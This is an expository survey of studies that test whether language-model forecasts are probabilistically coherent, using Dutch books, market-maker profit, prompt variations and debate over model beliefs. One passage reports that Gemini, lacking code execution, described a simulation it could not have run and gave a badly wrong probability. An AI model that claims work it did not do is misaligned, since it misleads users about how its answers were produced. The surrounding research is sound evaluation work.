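This way of testing language models as forecasters began with Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to find mistakes in systems that are better than any human judge, and they started with the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It plays far better than people, who can rarely tell whether its evaluation of a position is right. But rotating the board cannot change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. In rare cases, rotating or mirroring a position changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%.

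Fluri and colleagues then tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions. They checked four rules and measured violations of each on its own scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the share of cases with a violation above 0.2.

| Rule | Size of a violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
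| Rewording does not change the answer | Largest difference between versions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only rise, or only fall, over time | (1 − rank correlation with the correct order)/2 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the difference | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers also asked the models exactly the same question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the large violations they had seen with reworded questions.

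The models score worst on the last row, which tests Bayes' rule, but that test has a stricter scale than the one for negation. Because its score takes a square root, the two products need to differ by only 0.04 to count as a large violation, whereas the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to a total at least 0.2 away from 1. Fluri and colleagues took GPT-4's poor result on Bayes' rule as a sign that complex checks might keep exposing failures in much better models, but some of the gap between its 58.8% on that test and 10.9% on negation may come from the scale.

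The researchers also found that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others. When they told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together, its rate of large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rate of large rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Profit against a logarithmic market maker

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) replaced the separate scales with a single one. It treats the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, a program that raises the price of a contract as people buy it and lowers the price as they sell. A trader who moves the price from p to q gains ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where a negative number is a loss. Every trade moves the price against the trader, and a sure profit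 is no longer possible once the prices are coherent, so this method doesn't need the rule limiting stakes that fixed prices require.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b. A trader moves the two prices to q and 1 − q. If the event happens, the trader's total gain is

ln(q/a) + ln(q/(1 − b)),

and if it does not, the gain is

ln((1 − q)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − q)/b).

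The best guaranteed profit G comes from choosing q so that these two amounts are equal. Setting each equal to G and taking exponentials gives

q² = e^G × a(1 − b) and (1 − q)² = e^G × (1 − a)b.

Taking square roots and adding them, the left-hand sides sum to 1, so

G = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

For the forecaster who says 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the square roots are about 0.5477 and 0.4472, and G is about 0.0102. The trader lowers the rain price to about 0.5505 and the no-rain price to about 0.4495. If it rains, the trader loses 0.0861 on the rain contract and gains 0.0962 on the no-rain contract. If it stays dry, the trader gains 0.1167 on the rain contract and loses 0.1065 on the no-rain contract.

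These prices match the nearest coherent answers found earlier for the logarithmic score, and the profit matches the guaranteed improvement. For questions without conditions, the profit from betting with the market maker therefore equals the accuracy measure of incoherence. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01. They chose this cutoff to match a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency, so the rain forecaster narrowly fails.

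This measure and profit per unit of total stake can disagree about which of two errors is worse.

| Event | Negation | Distance of the sum from 1 | Profit per unit of total stake | Profit against the market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.0102 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.0571 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.4862 |

For a small error of size d near probability p, the profit against the market maker is roughly d²/(4p(1 − p)), so it grows with the square of the error and is larger when p is near 0 or 1. In the third row, the model assigns 0.01 to the negation, but its answer for the event implies 0.11, eleven times as much. Someone insuring against a rare disaster would care far more about that difference than the difference between 0.5 and 0.6, and only the market maker's scale reflects this.

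The drawback is that the profit has no upper limit. If a model assigns probability 0 to both an event and its negation, the formula gives an infinite profit, and one such pair would make an average over thousands infinite. By contrast, the profit per unit of total stake cannot exceed 0.5 for an event and its negation.

The same approach works for conditional questions, where the trade on "B if A happens" is cancelled if A does not happen. If a model gives a to A, b to B given A, and c to both, the profit is

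−2 ln( √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) ).

In effect, the trader compares c, the forecaster's probability that both events happen, with ab, the probability implied by the other two answers. A forecaster who says 0.5 for rain, 0.6 for wind if it rains and 0.4 for both loses about 0.011, because the first two answers imply 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for both. For most of the more complicated rules, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit numerically.

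They also use a second measure that makes an explicit allowance for noise. Imagine a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often each event happened. The reported numbers would be slightly inconsistent by chance. For an event and its negation, the second measure is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

and the answers fail if it exceeds 0.129, which such a simulation would rarely do. The rain forecaster scores 0.143 and fails, while someone who says 0.50 and 0.59 scores 0.128 and passes. The researchers chose 400 to set the strictness of the test. It is not an estimate of how noisy any particular model is.

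### Ten rules tested on real questions

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the events had been decided by September 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models tested. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as the negation of a question or the combination of two. To avoid absurd pairings, such as the value of SpaceX given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, a model rated how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each rule. Another model call rejected questions that lacked the intended logical relation. This filter is a weak point because any faulty question it misses looks like incoherence in the forecaster.

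Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of questions, with each question asked separately. The table gives the share of sets on which OpenAI's o1-mini failed the market-maker test. The last two columns give the correlation, across all forecasters, between average profit and the Brier score. A positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Rule | o1-mini failures: platforms | o1-mini failures: news | Correlation: platforms | Correlation: news |
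|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is in the permitted range | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is in the permitted range | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
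| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same product rule for three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B) | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The failure rates are high for o1-mini, which was one of the best reasoning models at the time. But all the models in the study, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

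The two product rules had the strongest correlations with accuracy overall, and one reason may be that vague answers do not satisfy them. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten rules. The three it fails are the two product rules and the rule for "B but not A", which had the highest correlations on the news questions.

When all ten rules were combined, the market-maker measure had correlations with the Brier score of 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The noise-tolerant measure had stronger correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. These figures come from only about a dozen forecasters, and general ability may explain much of the link. A model's error rate on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score, not far below those of the market-maker measure. Paleka and colleagues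 left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score from always saying 0.5. Including the weakest models would probably have strengthened the correlations.

A combined score can improve while the result on one check gets worse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of past events and applied these checks before and after training. It reports that the market-maker profit fell by 15% overall but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 for an event and its negation.

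Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028, which anyone can use now to test a forecaster's coherence. They tried using the trader's final prices as corrected forecasts.

### Fifteen models and one hundred stock-days

For the largest of these studies, Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. The prompts gave each stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. Of the 365,100 requests, all but 19,600 went to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. This model had seemed unusually coherent in early trials on other data, and OpenAI had released it before the first sampled date, which limited the risk that it had learned the outcomes in training. It answered each of the 14 questions five times for every stock and date. The other 14 models answered each question once.

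GPT-OSS-120B had an average guaranteed loss of 0.0021 per unit of total stake, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0015 to 0.0027. This is about 40 times the most that rounding could produce, but still small. On average, changing the answers in a set by at most about 0.2 percentage points each would have made them coherent. The loss was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 for only six.

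At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average loss of 0.199. A model that gave a probability of 0.7 to both an event and its negation would have a loss of 0.2. Because the 14 other models answered only once, the results do not separate stable contradictions from random variation in their answers.

The models' average guaranteed losses differed by a factor of about 100, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had guaranteed losses that differed by clearly more than chance would explain, but only 32 had Brier scores that did.

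The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because daily stock returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster who knew the exact chances would still average about 0.205 on these 14 events, so no model could do much better than the others. Incoherence also has a limited effect on this score. For a guaranteed loss of 0.2, the dominance theorem ensures that some coherent set of probabilities would lower the total squared error by at least 0.04, or about 0.003 per event. Accuracy might vary far more in a field where good forecasters do much better than bad ones.

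Memorization may explain part of the correlation. Several of the other models have training cutoffs after the sample period, so their training data may include some of the outcomes. A model that had memorized what a stock did would be accurate, and it would also be coherent because that outcome would determine the answers to all 14 questions.

### Adding events that link stocks or days

More demanding sets of questions exposed more incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks, then asked the 14 questions about each stock and 16 more about both, such as whether A would fall sharply while B rose slightly. Just including the second stock's history made the answers about a single stock less coherent. Combining the two sets of 14 questions gave a loss equal to the larger of the two separate losses, because the bettor puts the whole stake on the best available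 Dutch book. Adding the 16 joint questions raised the average loss by 0.0024, which is more than the average loss in the original test.

They found the same pattern over several days. The lists contained 14, 52, 122 and 248 events for horizons of one, two, three and four days. At each horizon beyond one day, questions that linked the days exposed more incoherence than questions about each day separately. Losses at different horizons are harder to compare because every prompt mentioned the full period, and the model's answers about the next day alone were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

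A longer list might raise the loss by offering the bettor more choices. To rule this out, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Each list had the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In the closely linked lists, the joint events covered every way one range could occur, such as A falling sharply while B did each of four things. Their probabilities must add up to the probability that A falls sharply. In the other lists, each joint event belonged to a different range of A, so no such sum applied. The average loss was higher for the closely linked lists, by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days.

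GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.002 comes from 14 simple events involving one stock on one day. Comparing it with o1-mini's failure rates does not show progress, because the politics and business questions o1-mini answered were much less uniform and came without a table of past data.

### Changing the prompt

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 next-day events in different ways, the loss changed.

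The loss went down when the prompt listed how many of the past 60 returns were in each range. It rose sharply when the prompt instead contained instructions for the model to count the returns itself, start from the resulting proportions and then apply its own judgement. Proportions from a correct count are always coherent, so the increase probably came from counts or adjustments that differed between conversations. Naming the company raised the loss a little, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

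Irrelevant remarks also increased the loss. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, and at least six of the notes caused a significant increase. These included remarks about having had coffee, being scared about the stock and having a phone battery at 70%. The two largest increases came from a note that the person felt optimistic and from one that read "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The worst notes raised the loss about tenfold, to around 0.02.

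The gut feeling could do this because the same note accompanied every question, including questions about an event and its negation, and 70% cannot be right for both. Suppose the model would otherwise have answered 0.30 and 0.70, and the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.34 and 0.70, which would each look reasonable alone but together give a guaranteed loss of 0.02.

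Grouping the questions reduced the loss most. Asking about an event and its negation together lowered the loss, but asking about two loosely related events together raised it. When the researchers put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the loss almost vanished, and what remained was about as large as rounding could produce. The model can evidently answer this list coherently when given all the questions at once. But few users would ask for forecasts this way, and the result covers only one model and a short list. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also compares separate and joint questioning, using questions about real events.

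Averaging up to five answers to each question helped much less. It lowered the loss only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Most of this model's incoherence was a stable response to the wording of each question.

All these experiments used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was already very coherent in its subject. They do not show how much a less coherent model would react to the same notes, or whether the ranking of the 15 models would stay the same with a different prompt. The tenfold increase started from a very low level, and even with the worst note, GPT-OSS-120B had about a tenth of the loss that Mistral Small 3.2 had without any note.

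### Forecasts for distant dates

The method is most useful when outcomes are years away. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on the first trading day after the second, fifth and tenth anniversaries of each date, assuming that the stock was still listed. Those days fall between August 2027 and December 2035, so nobody can yet calculate a Brier score for the answers. The average guaranteed losses were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 respectively, between three and four times the loss for questions about the next day. The longer wait may not be the cause, since the loss was no higher at ten years than at two. The prompts for these questions were also longer and included instructions about companies that might disappear in the meantime.

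## Whether a language model's answers express one set of beliefs

A Dutch book counts against a reasoner only if that reasoner set all the prices. A bettor can also profit by trading with two people who disagree, even if neither has contradicted themselves. When a researcher puts each question to a language model in a new conversation, the same model produces every answer, but without seeing the others. It is disputed whether such answers are more like the opinions of one person or of several.

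Exploitable answers can have three causes. One is random variation, since a model usually generates its words partly at random. Averaging repeated answers removes this variation. Another is dependence on wording or context, where the average answer changes even though the question's meaning stays the same. A researcher can detect this by rewording the question with the randomness switched off. The third is contradiction within a single context, where later answers conflict with earlier ones that were included in the model's input. Andrews and Sarkar's experiments with irrelevant notes and joint questioning suggested that the cause was mainly wording and context.

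### Separate conversations and a single conversation

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal compared the two ways of asking. They built 30 scenarios from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions about real events. Ten scenarios pair a question with its negation, and ten pair a question with a rewording. Each of the other ten repeats one question with six thresholds, for example whether Nvidia's share price will close below $150, $140 and so on down to $100 during 2026. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which has no reasoning mode.

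For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book when the model gave its answers in separate conversations. The table shows three of Gemini's pairs of answers, with the guaranteed loss per unit of total stake for each.

| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% | 0.115 |
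| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% | 0.100 |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.035 |

When the researchers asked the related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. It also fell markedly for Qwen.

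The rates for separate conversations probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted any violation, however small, and sampled the models' words at random, so chance accounts for an unknown share of the violations. A set of six thresholds also counts as a failure if any one of its 15 pairs is in the wrong order. A few scenarios lack the intended logical link. One treats "Elon Musk will be removed as chief executive of Tesla" and "Musk will still be chief executive" as opposites, but both would be false if he resigned. Another treats a court blocking a set of postal voting rules as the same event as striking them down. Qwen gave blocking 70% and striking down 60%, which is coherent because a court can block rules temporarily without striking them down.

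The drop between the two settings is harder to dismiss, because both used the same questions. However, a model that can see its first answer can match it even if it arrived at that answer by chance, so agreement within a conversation does not show that the model had a settled opinion beforehand. Suppose Gemini answered whichever Taiwan question came first as it did in the table, then subtracted that answer from 100% to answer the other. It would put the probability of a blockade at 35% in one order and 12% in the other. Each conversation would be coherent, but a bettor with access to both could gain 0.23 on every pair of contracts.

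The researchers also tested how well models revise probabilities within a conversation. For one test, they invented proteins and laboratory measurements with stated statistics so that they could calculate the correct answer. In one case, a measurement was about 29 times as likely for one protein as for the closest alternative. The two proteins started with equal probabilities, so the correct revised probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the correct figures with reasoning.

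In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the natural method is to simulate the experiment many times. When Gemini couldn't run code, it described a simulation it could not have run and gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct probability was 0.261. When it could write and run a program, it gave 0.266.

Another test used Twenty Questions, with animals to guess. The researchers compared each model's overall probabilities with those implied by its own judgements about single questions and animals, which tested consistency rather than knowledge. Without reasoning, the models became inconsistent after a few questions, but Gemma with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten. Filbry, Melo and Gal recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their probabilities, which would keep them coherent from one conversation to the next.

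### Two authors in one corpus

Dragonevskiy argues that a model trained to predict text can give inconsistent answers in different contexts even if it learns perfectly. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages about a disputed claim, half by an author who always asserts it and half by an author who always denies it. The first author writes formally 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The first author therefore wrote 350 of the 500 formal passages but only 150 of the 500 informal ones. A perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one.

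The model is coherent within each style, since it gives the claim 0.7 and its denial 0.3 in a formal conversation, and gives the claim 0.3 and its denial 0.7 in an informal one. But a bettor can buy a contract on the claim at 0.3 in an informal conversation and sell one at 0.7 in a formal one. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.4 whether or not the claim is true, which is 0.2 per unit of total stake.

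More training text or a larger model would not help, because 0.7 and 0.3 are the correct predictions of what comes next in the two kinds of passage. Dragonevskiy attributes the fault to the training objective, which never compares the probabilities a model gives the same claim in two contexts.

The conclusion follows for a model that only imitates such a corpus. But chat models also go through later training, for instance on which replies people prefer, and this may weaken the link between style and opinion. The argument is therefore a reason to look for differences between contexts, but their size has to be measured.

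### Experiment E-A0

Dragonevskiy measured these differences in four small models, in an experiment called E-A0. It used 600 groups of logically related claims, some about real facts, such as capital cities, and others about invented things. Each claim appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian, a true-or-false question in English and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy calculated each probability from the model's predictions for the first piece of its reply, so random word choice did not affect it.

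Before the experiment, Dragonevskiy decided that if the median guaranteed loss was below 0.05 for every model, incoherence would be too small to matter and the project would end. All four medians were below 0.05, which met the condition for stopping. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for the registered measure but then examined the results in more detail. The cross-format profits below come from that later analysis and are for trading the same claim between the Russian yes-or-no format and the English true-or-false one.

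| Model | Median loss (registered measure) | Average cross-format profit per unit staked | Share of claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The registered measure was low partly because a model can pass most of its tests without understanding the claims. A model that says "yes" to everything gives the same answer when a claim is reworded, and it accepts a combined claim and both its parts. It fails only when it is also asked about the negation. In the Russian yes-or-no format, the smallest model's median loss on claims and their negations was 0.472, close to the maximum of 0.5. A later check found that the 3B and 7B Qwen models gave answers near 0 or 1 on most claims, so their low medians may reflect blanket confidence as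 much as coherence.

The largest model's errors were concentrated in certain subjects. On tests that used negations and rewordings, its median loss was close to zero for capital cities but 0.43 for comparing mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. Dragonevskiy takes this to mean that the model is unstable where it does not know the answer.

The cross-format profits fit the two-author argument but are weak evidence for it. The two formats differ in language as well as the form of the answer, and a small model may understand one language less well. Nobody varied the authors in the training text, and Dragonevskiy also says that matching a theorem to a pattern found afterwards does not test the theorem.

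E-A0 also exposed three faults in the elicitation. In the first run, the label of one option began with the same piece of text as the Russian word for "true", which inverted some answers, so Dragonevskiy discarded the run. A template for a reasoning mode occupied the position where the answer should have started. Answers in the numbered format hardly correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped when an irrelevant sentence came first. Comparing prices between formats revealed all three faults, which a filter that rejected replies outside the expected options had missed. A cross-format Dutch book can therefore be evidence of a faulty measurement as well as of an inconsistent model.

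### Rewording the request for confidence

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, isolated the effect of wording. The researchers had nine models answer factual questions and then give a confidence level. They switched off the random choice of words and asked for the confidence level in seven ways. These varied the scale (0 to 1, a percentage or a score out of 10), replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or asked the model to choose a phrase on a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

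For each answer, they calculated the standard deviation of the stated confidence across the seven versions. It averaged 0.096 over all the models, with 0.055 for GPT-4o and 0.249 for the smallest model, OLMo 7B, which was hardly better than the 0.272 they got from random numbers. In one case GPT-4o correctly named the frog in a children's television series, but its confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the request.

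Some of this variation may come from translating phrases into numbers with a fixed table. Changing only the scale or the key word had less effect than switching to phrases. Rewording the instruction to answer the question while keeping the request for confidence the same had little effect, with an average standard deviation of 0.032.

Xia and colleagues found that other methods of measuring confidence were steadier than asking the model how confident it is. One method uses a formula fitted to known results to rescale the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The standard deviation of its scores averaged 0.016. But steady scores can be a sign that a method is uninformative. In two of the study's examples, this method scored a correct answer between 0.64 and 0.68 and a wrong answer between 0.62 and 0.69.

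### Whether there is a belief to grade

If wording can change a model's stated probability this much, the probability may not express a belief at all. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that because language models predict words, they cannot avoid being incoherent across separate conversations. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and the model divides its predictions among three individually coherent opinions about them.

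| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always chooses the most likely answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B, following the first opinion. For "A or B" it gives 30%, because the other two opinions share that figure and have a combined weight of 0.6. With contracts that pay $100, a bettor can sell the model one on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then buy one on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel and the model loses $40. A person unsure which opinion was right would average them, giving coherent probabilities of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Choosing answers at random according to their weights is worse, since the model can then give different answers to the same question.

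Goldstein's argument works only if the model remains unsure which number to say. Goldstein accepts that a model certain of its answers could avoid incoherence, but expects training on varied text to prevent such certainty. This seems too strong, because a model that reasons before it answers can calculate the average first, and GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answer when Andrews and Sarkar asked again. A model that gives the same answer every time can still be incoherent, but it lacks the uncertainty that makes incoherence unavoidable in Goldstein's argument.

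Goldstein sees no such barrier within one conversation. A model that has already given answers of 30% and 40% can use those answers to work out that only 70% is consistent with them. This suggests that each conversation may have its own agent, whose opinions last only as long as that conversation. On this view, a Dutch book across conversations is like a trade with two different people. The low rates that Filbry, Melo and Gal found within one conversation fit this view.

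Goldstein also doubts that the underlying model has beliefs at all, because many theories require beliefs to produce broadly coherent choices. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, go further and argue that ChatGPT does not think, because thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT would not count as rational, since it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, hold that coherence is a proper standard for only some language models. They measure strength of belief by how likely the model is to reply "yes". Goldstein objects that beliefs guide action together with desires, whereas these probabilities produce words directly.

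### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model has a belief, a single number should be enough to predict many of its answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case. In some they asked for a probability, and in others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds.

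One number for each case was estimated from some of a model's answers and used to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of comparisons correctly. Using two numbers for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

A model whose answers all follow from a single underlying number can still be open to a Dutch book. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate threshold to each yes-or-no decision, so a model that always bet as if an event were 0.1 less likely than it said would be just as predictable as one that bet on its stated probability. A bettor could still profit from the gap. In a harder test, they fitted the relationship between the number and the decision using two ways of describing a decision, then predicted the answers to a third. The predictions stayed accurate for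 the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones.

The belief may also belong to a conversation rather than to the model. Smolin and Wilder split conversations into branches after the model had started to reason and found that its beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on. Two conversations that begin with the same question could therefore end with different beliefs.

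*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a model acts on the probability it states. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% chance of disease and then, in separate conversations, decides which of them to test. If the patients it tests are ill more often than the others, the model is using information that the 60% doesn't reflect. Smolin and Wilder applied the same idea to the beliefs they estimated and found that, in capable models, those beliefs left out little of the information the models used.

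A model can also give the same probability in two conversations without holding the same belief in both. Someone who has seen 6 heads in 8 tosses of a coin and someone who has seen 48 in 64 may both put the chance of heads at 75%. If ten tails follow, the share of heads falls to 33% for the first person but only to 65% for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that models with 8 to 12 billion parameters treat a written summary as worth a few dozen observations, whether it reports 8 or 64. The largest models tested, with up to 397 billion parameters, were no better at matching this weight to the evidence. A model could therefore give the same probability whether it reads the full list of tosses or a summary, but respond differently to the same new evidence.

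### Which answers have to agree

In the two-author example, the model's answers are sensible conditional predictions because a formal style is evidence about who wrote the passage. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that users are not drawn from the corpus, and that the language and format they freely choose for a question are not evidence about the claim. He requires a single price only for wordings that the model's deployer has declared equivalent.

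This reply works for true rewordings, but it can be hard to tell which wordings are equivalent. "Will the strike still be on by Friday?" implies that a strike has started, whereas "Will there be a strike on Friday?" does not. A model with no other information should give the first question a higher probability of yes.

For people who rely on a deployed system, the consequences of a difference between its answers matter more than the cause. Suppose a firm uses a model to quote prices for event contracts and starts a new conversation for each request. If a polite request gets a price of 0.4 and a blunt one gets 0.3 for the same contract, a trader can buy at 0.3, sell at 0.4 and gain 0.1 every time. The firm loses this money even if the two quotes didn't come from a single agent. Someone who does all their work in one conversation is not exposed to such trades and has more reason to care about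 contradictions within that conversation.

The guaranteed loss therefore depends on which trades the bettor is allowed to make. A bettor may be limited to one conversation, allowed to trade across conversations with identical wording, or allowed to use any equivalent wording. Allowing more trades can raise the loss but never lower it, so a model can look almost coherent to one auditor and badly incoherent to another. Capable models do well within a conversation, so tests that allow more trades are more likely to distinguish between them, but these tests also depend more on the auditor's judgement of which questions mean the same thing.

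The effect of context also varies by subject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how well a model's factual judgements persist as the surrounding information changes. The median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities but 0.71 for the medical uses of treatments. Among judgements that the models held with equal probability, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83% of model-subject combinations.

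## Whether removing exploitability makes forecasts better

Paleka et al. and Andrews and Sarkar found that models that give more coherent answers tend to forecast more accurately, but this may be because more capable models are better at both. To test whether coherence itself improves accuracy, researchers have removed incoherence from finished forecasts, or trained models to avoid losing bets, and then measured accuracy again.

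### Repairing implausible forecasts

The link also appears among recent AI agents that research each question for several minutes before answering. FutureSearch's 2026 study *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compares nine such agents, built on models that include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents answered 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known, using a frozen copy of the web so they could not look up the outcomes.

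The best agents rarely break logical rules, so FutureSearch looked for combinations of answers that are logically consistent but implausible. In its example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These answers allow no Dutch book, because Austria is one such country and 7% is below 8%. But they imply an implausible 7/8 chance that Russia will invade Austria if it invades any European country other than Ukraine.

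A reviewing model read groups of related forecasts and changed the probabilities to remove combinations like this one. It worked through the questions in date order so that later questions could not affect its changes. FutureSearch measured each agent's inconsistency by how far these changes moved its probabilities, in percentage points per question.

The agent built on Opus 5 needed the least repair (0.96 points) and had the best Brier score, while the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and had the worst. Across all nine agents, inconsistency and Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.85. The inconsistency measure also distinguished 26 of the 36 pairs of agents without using any outcomes, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

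The repairs improved all nine Brier scores, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The agents that needed more repair generally gained more. The gains are small, but the agents' scores were close, and 0.003 was about the gap between second and fourth place. Most questions had no related questions for the reviewer to compare them with. The average gain on the forecasts the reviewer changed was 0.0048.

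The study is evidence that removing some kinds of inconsistency improves forecasts, but its measure covers much more than guaranteed loss. Repairing the Russian example requires the reviewing model to judge how plausible an attack on Austria is. The repairs may therefore help partly because they add a second opinion about the world, and an agent may need little repair partly because it shares the reviewer's opinions. Having the same model review each forecast separately would show how much of the gain comes from comparing related forecasts.

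In *The shared world model behind every forecast*, FutureSearch, which also builds forecasting systems, presents the repair step as a feature of its product. The company acknowledges that an agent answering 50% to every question would be perfectly consistent but useless, so the measure is informative only for agents whose individual forecasts are already reasonable. It also treats the result for Opus 5 as provisional because the model's training data run to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, although several tests found no sign that the model had learned the outcomes.

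### Forecasts assembled from several models

A system that divides its work among several models has another source of incoherence, because each model receives only part of the problem. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which each of four models was given one sector and estimated the probability that the sector would produce the largest American AI start-up to go public in 2026. None of the models was told that the four sectors covered every possibility. Their probabilities added up to 2.50, so a bettor could have sold the system contracts on all four sectors for 2.50 and paid out 1.

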